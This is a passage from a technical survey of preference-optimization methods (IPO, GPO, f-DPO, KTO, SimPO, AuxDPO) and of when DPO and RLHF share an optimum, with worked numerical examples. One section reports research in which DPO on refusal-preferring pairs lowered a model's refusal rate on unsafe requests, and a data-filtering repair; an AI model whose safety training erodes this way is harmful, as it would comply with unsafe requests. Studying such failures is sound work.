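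Maximizing log-odds puts heavy weight on small gains in support when support is already near 100%. Raising a response's support from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. By the formula for $\pi^*$, the optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero for any value of β, because no finite KL penalty can offset an infinite reward.

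Labels in a dataset are often unanimous, even though people may rarely all agree. If 80% of people prefer A to B and a developer asks three of them, all three choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Most datasets have only one label per pair, which guarantees unanimity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards needed to fit unanimous labels exactly. In their account, this underfitting protects the policy, and DPO lacks that protection because it doesn't train a reward model.

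Their remedy is a bounded $\Psi$, and the simplest is $\Psi(p)=p$, which gives IPO. The objective becomes the policy's average win rate against $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. At its optimum, the log-ratio gap

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

equals the difference between the two responses' win rates against $\mu$, divided by $\tau$. Nobody knows these win rates, but if $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the same $\mu$, a single label can stand in for the difference without changing the loss's minimum. The label is 1 for the pair in winning order, which gives a target of $1/\tau$, and 0 in losing order, which gives a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors leaves, up to a constant, $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$.

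With $\tau = 0.1$ and unanimous raters, IPO's target is a log-ratio gap of 5. If the reference policy gave two responses equal probability, IPO stops when the preferred one is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. The gap is finite but still allows a large shift from the reference policy. DPO can also produce a large shift when raters disagree. With β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, and 70% of raters preferring A, DPO's optimum gives A a probability of 99.98%, compared with 88% for IPO.

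Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems without a language model. In one, the dataset has three responses and one comparison per pair, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $c$. DPO drove the probability of $a$ to 1 at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when $\tau$ was large. Solving for the minimum of IPO's loss at $\tau = 1$ gives probabilities of 45% for $a$, 32% for $b$ and 23% for $c$.

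Another of their results is harder to accept. They tested four responses, one of which beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that DPO at $\tau = 0.1$ chose a different response because it beats one rival 99% of the time. But if all pairs are equally common, minimizing the logistic loss reproduces each response's expected number of wins. The response with the 75% win rate averages 2.25 wins in three comparisons and the one DPO chose averages 1.49, so DPO's optimum also ranks the 75% winner first. The choice they saw must come from sampling or incomplete training.

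### Any convex function of the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, generalized a different part of the derivation. They kept the margin, $v = \beta h$ for the preferred and rejected responses, and replaced the logistic loss with a convex function $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(v)\big].$$

They require $f$ to slope downwards at $v=0$, so that training starts by favouring the preferred response. Three existing methods fit:

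| Method | $f(v)$ | Name in the classification literature | Slope once the margin is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-v})$ | Logistic loss | Negative, shrinking towards 0 |
| IPO | $(v-1)^2$ | Squared loss | Positive beyond 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-v)$ | Hinge loss | Exactly 0 beyond 1 |

The original SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.

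The main insight is that a reward model is a binary classifier, as the classification names of the losses suggest. It predicts which of two responses a judge chose from the sign of the difference in their scores. Ideally, training would minimize the number of wrong predictions, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Statisticians have for decades studied smooth or convex substitutes for it. Any of these can serve as $f$, and existing results about that substitute then apply.

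For example, the margin that minimizes the hinge loss doesn't depend on the size of the majority. In the earlier case with two responses, that margin is 1 whether 60% or 95% of raters prefer A, while the margin that minimizes the logistic loss grows with the majority.

The template has also supported theorems about the whole family of losses. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses the general loss, rather than treating each $f$ separately, to analyse how often a trained model ranks new pairs correctly when some training labels are wrong.

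Tang and colleagues also generalize the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. They prove that the policy minimizing the GPO loss is the optimal KL-regularized policy for a reward function that minimizes the same loss $f$ over reward differences. The proof uses DPO's change of variables. Every reward function has an optimal policy with the same margins, and hence the same loss, so the best policy corresponds to the best reward. Like the DPO result, the theorem assumes an unrestricted policy, full support and a global minimum.

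The theorem pairs each loss with its own version of RLHF. IPO is paired with RLHF that uses a reward model trained on squared error, and SLiC with RLHF that uses one trained on hinge loss. The theorem therefore does not imply that DPO, IPO and SLiC share an optimum with one another or with the RLHF used for InstructGPT.

The losses differ most in the tail of $f$, shown in the last column of the table. When the margin is already large, the logistic loss keeps widening it, the squared loss narrows it, and the hinge loss does not change it. Tang and colleagues conclude that the tail determines how strongly a loss regularizes at a given β, and that DPO needs a larger β than IPO or SLiC for the same effect.

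Papers scale β differently, so comparing its values across them requires care. In the table above, the squared loss has its minimum at $\beta h = 1$, so the target for $h$ is 10 when β is 0.1. The original IPO target is $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when τ is 0.1. These targets correspond to odds of 22,026 to 1 and 148 to 1, respectively, and a developer who copies the value from one version to the other changes the strength of regularization by a factor of two. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by $1/\beta$, so a larger β there means less regularization.

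Three more losses in Tang and colleagues' table had no counterpart among alignment methods: the exponential loss, a truncated squared loss that is flat beyond 1, and the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{v})^2$. The Savage loss levels off for badly misranked pairs, which makes it concave at margins below about −0.7. The paper's definition of the family requires convex losses and so excludes the Savage loss, but its equivalence theorem still covers that loss because the proof never uses convexity.

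### Changing the divergence

Both generalizations keep the log-ratio, which came from the KL penalty. A different penalty gives a different score. An f-divergence measures the distance from the reference policy as the average, under the reference policy, of $G(u)$, where $u = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and $G$ is a convex function with $G(1)=0$. Repeating the derivation with this penalty gives $r(y) = \beta\,G'(u)$ plus a constant that again cancels. The loss is then

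$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,G'(u_w) - \beta\,G'(u_l)\big).$$

The usual penalty, reverse KL, has $G(u) = u\log u$ and gives DPO. Forward KL has $G(u) = -\log u$, so $G'(u) = -1/u$. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward gap to be matched is 1. Under reverse KL, the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one must rise by a factor of 22,026. Under forward KL, if the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the rejected one only needs to fall to about a tenth of its reference probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it concentrates probability on a few high-reward responses, and forward KL as mode-covering.

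*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which introduced this family as f-DPO, found that reverse KL usually aligned models best but made their outputs less diverse, and that other divergences could increase diversity with some loss of alignment. The method works poorly with some divergences, such as total variation, whose $G'$ takes only two values, so most changes in a response's probability would leave its score unchanged.

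GPO applies the function $f$ to the margin, while f-DPO applies the function $G$ inside the margin. A developer can choose $f$ and $G$ separately, so neither family contains the other.

### Offline regularization is not the KL penalty

A reader of the DPO derivation could suppose that training with β at 0.1 applies the KL penalty with β at 0.1. Tang and colleagues show that it applies something else. For small margins, a smooth $f$ is approximately

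$$f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2h^2.$$

The middle term favours the preferred response, and the last one pulls the policy back towards the reference. The last term has almost the same form as the KL penalty. If the pairs come from the policy itself, the gradient of the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$ equals the gradient of the KL divergence. In offline training the pairs come from the dataset, so although both penalties are smallest at the reference policy, they measure departures from it on different responses.

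The difference can be large. In the earlier example, where the dataset compares only A and B, the policies with probabilities (35%, 15%, 50%) and (7%, 3%, 90%) have the same offline loss for every $f$. Their KL divergences from a uniform reference policy are 0.10 and 0.71.

Tang and colleagues built a continuous example in which the policy is a copy of the reference distribution shifted sideways. The offline penalty had several minima, some far from a shift of zero, so a policy trained to minimize it could get stuck away from the reference. They then trained language models to summarize text and recorded both the offline penalty and the KL divergence. The two rose together while the policy stayed near the reference, where training begins, but with a small β the policy moved away quickly and the relation weakened. Near the reference, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 while the offline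 penalty went from about 0.03 to 3. Both grew about a hundredfold, so although Tang and colleagues describe this as far greater variation in the KL, it is fairer to say that the KL is about ten times as large, and that a small absolute increase in the offline penalty comes with an increase ten times as large in the KL.

They also tested whether the choice of $f$ affects quality. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the ground truth, relabelling the training data and scoring much smaller policies trained with each of the six losses. Quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, a pattern familiar from RLHF. All six losses reached a similar peak at a similar KL divergence, but the β needed to reach it was about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for most of the others.

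Near zero, the strength of regularization depends on $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and ½ for the logistic loss. If behaviour near zero alone determined the best β, the exponential loss should have worked best at the same β as the squared loss. Instead, it behaved like the logistic loss, whose tail it resembles, which suggests that the shape of the tail also affects the best β.

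The evidence that the best β depends on the loss comes mostly from this synthetic experiment. When Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and used the language model PaLM 2 to judge the summaries, every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the losses again reached similar peak performance. On this task at least, changing $f$ seems to have much the same effect as changing β.

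### When both responses become less likely

A margin is a difference, so it can grow while both of its terms fall. Suppose training starts from the reference policy, which gives the preferred response 40%, the rejected response 40% and everything else 20%. After training, the model could give them 73%, 7% and 20%, or 10%, 1% and 89%. The preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one in both cases, so every GPO loss is the same. But in the second case the preferred response has lost three quarters of its probability, and the loss does not depend on where that probability went.

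Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during such training. They call it benign if the probability shifts to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

It is less obvious why training would lead to the bad outcome. Rafailov and colleagues explain the DPO gradient as raising the likelihood of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, and each term has that effect on its own. But the two terms act on shared parameters. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a hidden vector and the token's own vector, called its unembedding. To widen the margin, the gradient moves the hidden vector along the difference between the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. When the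 two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may align with the unembedding of a third token, whose score then rises.

In an illustrative example, "Never" sits at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 along one direction. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves its hidden vector up this direction, and a step of size 1 changes each word's score by the same amount as its position. If the probabilities of "Never", "No" and "Yes" were 30%, 60% and 10% before the step, they are 8%, 41% and 51% after it. The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown as intended, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

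Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned the model on the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt per run. The figures are averages over ten prompts and show the largest fall during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable gainers of opposite or different meaning |
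|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | None; variants of "yes" gained |

The experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, so neither conflicts between training examples nor response length can be the cause of the failure. Results were similar with IPO, and without the initial fine-tuning. The IPO result fits the mechanism, because $f$ affects how far the hidden vector moves but not its direction. The analysis covers any convex loss on the margin, so here the shared template correctly predicts a shared failure.

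This can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they summed each response's hidden vectors over its tokens, then scored each pair by the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

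*DPO-Shift* (2025) later reported the same effect on test data, where DPO lowered the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses. It points to the way datasets are made as an explanation. For UltraFeedback, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the chosen and the rejected response, which can leave the two very similar.

In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. SimPO, which has no reference policy, sometimes left a model worse than SFT alone. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, Gemma3-4B scored 7.6 after SFT and 0.7 after SimPO. They attribute this to models "unlearning" good responses. The scores are weak evidence for that cause, because they used one SimPO setting for all models and a poor setting could also lower the scores. Their ablation is more persuasive, because it tests a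 term in their own loss that directly rewards the likelihood of the preferred response. Removing that term lowered Gemma's score on another test, MT-Bench, from 6.15 to 5.21, a larger drop than from removing any other term.

### Whether KTO and SimPO are instances of ΨPO

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* claims that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are all special cases of ΨPO. But it defines ΨPO as an average of a convex function of the margin, which is the definition of GPO. The original ΨPO applies $\Psi$ to a preference probability, and IPO's $\Psi$ is the identity, whereas the survey applies $\Psi$ to the margin and gives IPO's as $(z-1)^2$. The survey's theorem lists only DPO, IPO and SLiC. The survey puts the other methods in a table and asserts in the caption that they fit too.

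SimPO's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a margin that the preferred response must exceed. If all responses have the same length and the reference policy gives the two responses in each pair equal probability, this is a GPO loss with a shifted logistic $f$. Otherwise it isn't. Changing the reference policy changes the DPO margin and leaves SimPO's loss as it was, so the loss can't be a function of that margin. Razin and colleagues likewise treat SimPO separately from their general margin loss, because it weights the two log-probabilities differently. The original ΨPO fits no better. Its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for every choice of $\Psi$, while the reference policy appears nowhere in SimPO.

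KTO gives each response its own loss. In Afanasyev and Iov's form, a desirable response contributes $\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\hat r - z)\big)$ and an undesirable one $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\hat r - z)$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $z$ is a reference point estimated from the batch, and the $\lambda$s are weights. If $z$ is 0 and both weights are 1, a desirable response with an implicit reward of 1 and an undesirable one with 0 have a total loss of 0.77. With rewards of 3 and 2, the total is 0.93. The margin is 1 in both cases, so no function of the margin, convex or otherwise, reproduces KTO. This is consistent with Opal's conclusion that KTO is irreducible.

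KTO also falls outside the original ΨPO, because its data don't determine pairwise preferences. Suppose 60% of judges call A good and the same 60% call B good. All the judges might prefer A to B, or all might prefer B to A. ΨPO with an increasing $\Psi$ would favour a different response in each case, but KTO would receive the same labels in both.

Letting the function depend on lengths, individual rewards and the batch would extend the template to cover these methods. But the template would then no longer imply GPO's result that the trained policy is the optimal KL-regularized policy for some reward model.

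### Using a framework to generate new methods

The blank entries in Tang and colleagues' table were already suggestions for new methods. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, go further and combine parts from separate families. From PPO they take the ratio $\rho$ between a response's probability under the current policy and under a recent snapshot, which PPO clips to a narrow range to keep each update small. From DPO they take the implicit reward. Their first method, P²O, uses the margin

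$$\rho_w\,\hat r_w - \rho_l\,\hat r_l,$$

computes it with and without clipping $\rho$ to between 0.85 and 1.15, puts the smaller value into the logistic loss, and adds a KL penalty. Their second, PKTO, replaces the implicit rewards with KTO's distances from a reference point. The aim is to let developers train repeatedly on the same pairs without the policy drifting away.

Combining parts this way is quick, but the properties of the parts don't automatically carry over. Liu and colleagues state that PKTO becomes P²O when the reference point is 0 and the weights are 1. In the equations as printed, the term for the rejected response then has the wrong sign, so minimizing the loss would make that response more likely. This is probably a misprint.

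P²O has a subtler problem. If the gradient passes through $\rho$, as it does in PPO, then inside the clipping range the preferred response's contribution to the margin changes with its probability at a rate proportional to $1 + \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This rate is negative once the response falls below 37% of its reference probability, which likelihood displacement can cause, and the preference loss then lowers the response's probability further.

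The experiments are too small to settle whether the new losses are better. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 400 pairs from each of three datasets and tested them on 100. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and many of the reported gaps are smaller than that. On the Orca dataset, plain DPO beat P²O with both larger models, by 77% to 63% and by 80% to 73%, although Liu and colleagues write that P²O and PKTO consistently take the top two places. On UltraFeedback, all five methods they tested with Llama-3.2 did worse than chance, ranking fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

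## Where the equivalence of DPO and RLHF depends on its assumptions

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy assumes an unrestricted policy, but a real network can represent only some policies. The result still holds if the network can represent $\pi^*$, the optimum of the RLHF objective. If it cannot, the two methods lead to different policies, and which one is better depends on the data and the models.

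### What DPO computes when it cannot reach the optimum

Every setting of a network's weights defines a policy, and every policy defines an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so a given network can express only a limited set of reward functions. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the function in this set closest to the true reward, under a particular measure of distance.

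Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let $p_{ab}$ be the true chance that a judge prefers response $a$ to response $b$, $\hat p_{ab}$ the chance that the implicit rewards predict, and $n_{ab}$ the number of times the dataset compares the two. When labels are plentiful, DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab}\,\|\,\hat p_{ab}\big).$$

This holds because the logistic loss on a pair, averaged over judges, equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on how divided the judges are.

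If the policy class can express the true reward, the sum can reach zero, and the counts $n_{ab}$ make no difference as long as the comparisons link all the responses. If the policy class can't express it, the policy must fit some pairs badly, and the counts determine which ones. RLHF with an accurate reward model doesn't depend on the counts, because its second stage averages the reward over responses that the policy produces.

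### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues use a small example to prove that DPO can leave a policy worse than it was before training. A prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. θ starts at 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2.00. A negative θ makes response 2, the best one, more likely.

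Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Now suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards differ by $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets θ to $1/\beta$. With β at 10, θ is 0.1, the probabilities are 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the expected reward is

$$0.367\times 2 + 0.301\times 3 + 0.332\times 1 \approx 1.97.$$

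DPO has correctly learned that response 1 beats response 3. But this policy can only express that by making response 2 less likely.

RLHF with the true reward maximizes the expected reward minus 10 times the KL divergence. For small θ, the expected reward is about $2-\theta/3$ and the KL divergence is about $\theta^2/3$, so the objective is highest near θ = −0.05 (−0.053 without the approximation). The probabilities are then about 32%, 35% and 33%, and the expected reward is 2.02.

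These differences are small because a β of 10 keeps both policies close to the reference policy. With β at 0.1, DPO gives response 1 more than 99.99% of the time, for an expected reward of 2.00, while RLHF almost always gives response 2, for an expected reward of 3.00.

The result depends heavily on the comparisons. The table uses β = 10 again.

| Pairs that the dataset compares | DPO's θ | Expected reward |
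|---|---|---|
| Only 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| All three pairs, equally often | −0.04 | 2.01 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 2.02 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 2.07 |

The last row has the highest expected reward, but the policy has moved too far from the reference policy. The KL penalty of 0.13 reduces the RLHF objective to 1.94, below its starting value of 2.00.

If the other two pairs are equally common, θ turns positive only when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the dataset. A developer who sampled pairs from the uniform starting policy would avoid the failure because all three pairs would appear equally often. But developers often reuse preference data built from other models' responses, which may not contain the pairs in equal numbers.

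In the example, labels are unlimited and the loss is minimized exactly, so neither sampling noise nor the path of training causes the failure. The failure therefore differs from the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues traced to individual gradient steps.

### The AuxDPO repair

Near θ = 0, a small increase in θ moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves response 3 unchanged. The best small step for RLHF therefore depends only on the difference between the first two rewards. Gopalan and colleagues generalize this observation. When β is large, two reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy if their difference δ satisfies

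$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0,$$

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to each implicit reward during training and requires these numbers to satisfy the equation. These additions help fit the preferences without changing the policy that RLHF would choose.

In the example, the gradients at the start are 1, −1 and 0, so the equation requires $\delta_1=\delta_2$. The adjusted reward differences are $2\beta\theta$ for response 1 over 2, $\beta\theta+(\delta_1-\delta_3)$ for 1 over 3, and $-\beta\theta+(\delta_1-\delta_3)$ for 2 over 3. The true differences are −1, 1 and 2. The adjusted differences equal the true ones exactly when $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and $\delta_1-\delta_3=1.5$. With $\beta=10$, θ is −0.05, which matches RLHF's small step. The counts no longer matter, as long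 as the dataset includes at least two of the three pairs.

A real model has too many possible responses for this, so the practical version uses two adjustable numbers δ per training pair and a penalty for violating the equation. This weakens the link to the theory. The equation must hold for every model parameter, and a model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. Unless the gradients of different responses are linearly dependent, the equation holds exactly only when every δ is zero, which is plain DPO. The practical method then differs from DPO only to the extent that the penalty allows violations.

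AuxDPO still outperformed DPO in tests. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6%, 47.2% and 52.0%, respectively. Gopalan and colleagues also measured how well three models ranked pairs of responses, and AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve comparisons. But they did not compare these language models with ones trained by two-stage RLHF, which AuxDPO is meant to approximate, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO comes closer to RLHF or helps for another reason.

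### Either model can be the weak one

The comparison so far has favored RLHF by assuming a perfect reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets either the policy or the reward model be misspecified. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and evaluates each method by the true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
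|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent $\pi^*$** | Both methods reach $\pi^*$ | DPO reaches $\pi^*$; RLHF does no better and can do worse |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO does no better and can do worse | Either method can win |

The example for a weak policy uses the same one-parameter policy as before. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and all pairs are equally common. Matching the preference for response 1 over 3 requires a positive θ, and matching the preference for 2 over 3 requires a negative θ of the same size. The two effects cancel, so DPO leaves the policy uniform at every β, with an expected reward of 0.67. RLHF with β at 0.1 moves θ to about 10 or −10. The policy settles on one of the two good responses, since it cannot favour both, and its expected reward is almost 1.00. When β is above about a third, RLHF also leaves the policy uniform.

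Gopalan and colleagues call this reward function degenerate and symmetric. Their own example shows the worse outcome, in which DPO moves the wrong way, but the symmetric example shows that DPO can fail even when the comparisons are perfectly balanced.

Swapping the restrictions reverses the result. Suppose the policy is unrestricted but the reward model can only give the three responses scores of $\varphi$, $-\varphi$ and 0, plus a constant. The best fit now gives all three the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimize and the policy stays uniform. DPO fits the preferences directly, gives responses 1 and 2 about half the probability each, and gets a reward of almost 1.00.

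If both models have the same restriction, DPO and RLHF still produce the same policy, because they fit the same set of reward functions to the same data with the same loss. This holds even if that set does not contain the true reward, though the shared policy may then be poor.

In that case online DPO, which collects labels on responses from the current policy, can beat both methods. But Shi and colleagues also construct a case with a perfect reward model and a weak policy, in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even when it uses a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble RLHF's.

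They expect policies to be misspecified more often than reward models of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response is written. Its target for a token depends on how the reference policy would continue from there and how good those continuations would be, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy. This argument is related to the generation–verification gap, the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. It is also consistent with InstructGPT, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

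Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using another model from the same family as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Across three seeds, RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost to it when only the reward model was weak.

When both were weak, RLHF did worse than DPO, which was attributed to a reward model that was too weak. But the theory allows either method to win in that case. Predicting the winner would require measuring the quality of the explicit and implicit rewards before comparing the policies.

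### Sparse rewards and sample size

With limited data, RLHF might have an advantage even if the reward model and the policy can both represent their targets. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the policy can't because its target for the first token also depends on what is likely to follow, which brings in the other features.

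With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward differences shrinks like $k\log d/n$ for the reward model, while no estimator of the DPO policy can do better than about $d/n$. If there are $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 50$ matter, $k\log d$ is about 345. Ignoring constants, the reward model would need roughly a third as much data as DPO to reach the same error.

The faster rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is computationally hard. The proven rate for the efficient alternative is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and the lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$. In the example, this means a million comparisons, at which the guarantee for the efficient reward estimator is about 0.019 and DPO's error is about 0.001. These bounds therefore do not establish an advantage over DPO for a reward model that a developer could train.

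Their experiment is better evidence that an explicit reward model has a practical advantage. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, either as a reward model or with DPO, and the reward model did better than DPO as the data shrank.

### Which responses the data must cover

If the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability (full support), the implicit reward is well defined, but the data may still contain too little information about some responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO requires *global coverage*, meaning that for some finite $C$, no policy in the class makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. RLHF needs only *partial coverage*, which applies this requirement just to policies that stay close to the reference.

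With partial coverage, a policy can fit the preference data and still have an RLHF objective of minus infinity. In the earlier example, where the dataset compares only A and B, DPO's loss does not depend on the probability the policy gives to C. If the reference policy never produces C, any probability on C makes the KL divergence infinite. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it rules out C. IPO has the same weakness as DPO, even if it achieves the smallest possible error on the data.

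Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty would be large but finite. But $C$ can still be enormous. If the reference gives a response a probability of $10^{-50}$ and the class includes a policy that always produces that response, $C$ is at least $10^{50}$.

Global coverage is not enough for DPO either. In a one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues, each of the three responses starts with probability one third, so no policy can make any of them more than three times as likely, yet DPO still lowers the expected reward. Gopalan and colleagues also point out that the counterexample for partial coverage shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that DPO training would select it.

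*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes the coverage result to exploration, since PPO generates its own responses and can find good ones missing from the dataset. In two-stage RLHF, however, no judge labels the new responses. A reward model trained on the original dataset scores them, and its scores may be wrong for unfamiliar text. In *The Importance of Online Data*, RLHF's advantage comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy away from such text.

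This distinction affects which remedy to choose. The same survey describes HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, which need no labels. Iterative DPO collects new preference data from the current policy in each round, so it can also correct mistakes about unfamiliar responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already stressed that, even with an infinite dataset, whether DPO converges to $\pi^*$ depends on which policy generated the responses.

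Later work has weakened the coverage requirement for purely offline training. χPO, proposed by Huang and colleagues in 2024, replaces $\log u$ in DPO's implicit reward with $u+\log u$, where $u=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. If β is 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability, a reward difference of 1 makes the preferred response about 8.8 times as likely as under the reference policy with χPO, compared with 22,026 times with DPO. The extra term limits how much training raises the probability of responses that are rare under the reference policy. In f-DPO's terms, it corresponds to a different divergence penalty.

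Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Square χPO* that χPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match, while DPO's requires coverage of all policies in the class. Their variant of χPO replaces the logistic loss with the squared error in the predicted preference probability, so a single wrong label can add at most 1 to the loss, whereas the logistic loss has no such limit. They prove that when labels flip at random, the gap in expected reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which is the best possible rate. The theorems about χPO and its variant don't extend to DPO.

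### When more capacity does not help

A larger network can reduce the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but it can't help if the judges' preferences violate Bradley–Terry. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this violation with the triangle-curl, which applies Opal's transitivity test to the log-odds of the judges' preferences. It sums the log-odds around random triples of responses, squares each sum, and averages the squares. The average is zero exactly when some assignment of scores reproduces the preferences.

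In the earlier example with three 70% majorities, the sum is $0.85+0.85-0.85=0.85$, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues bound the best achievable logistic loss by one term for the network's limited capacity and another for the triangle-curl. More capacity shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

They also connect the loss to the share of pairs in which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference. A policy can do well on this measure and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, if the reference strongly favoured the rejected one.

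### Does the optimum have to favour the preferred response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this possibility breaks the equivalence. Let $\delta$ be the log of the odds that a policy gives the preferred response over the rejected one. The formula for the RLHF optimum implies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

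where $\Delta r$ is the difference in true reward. The optimum favours the preferred response only if $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the dataset.

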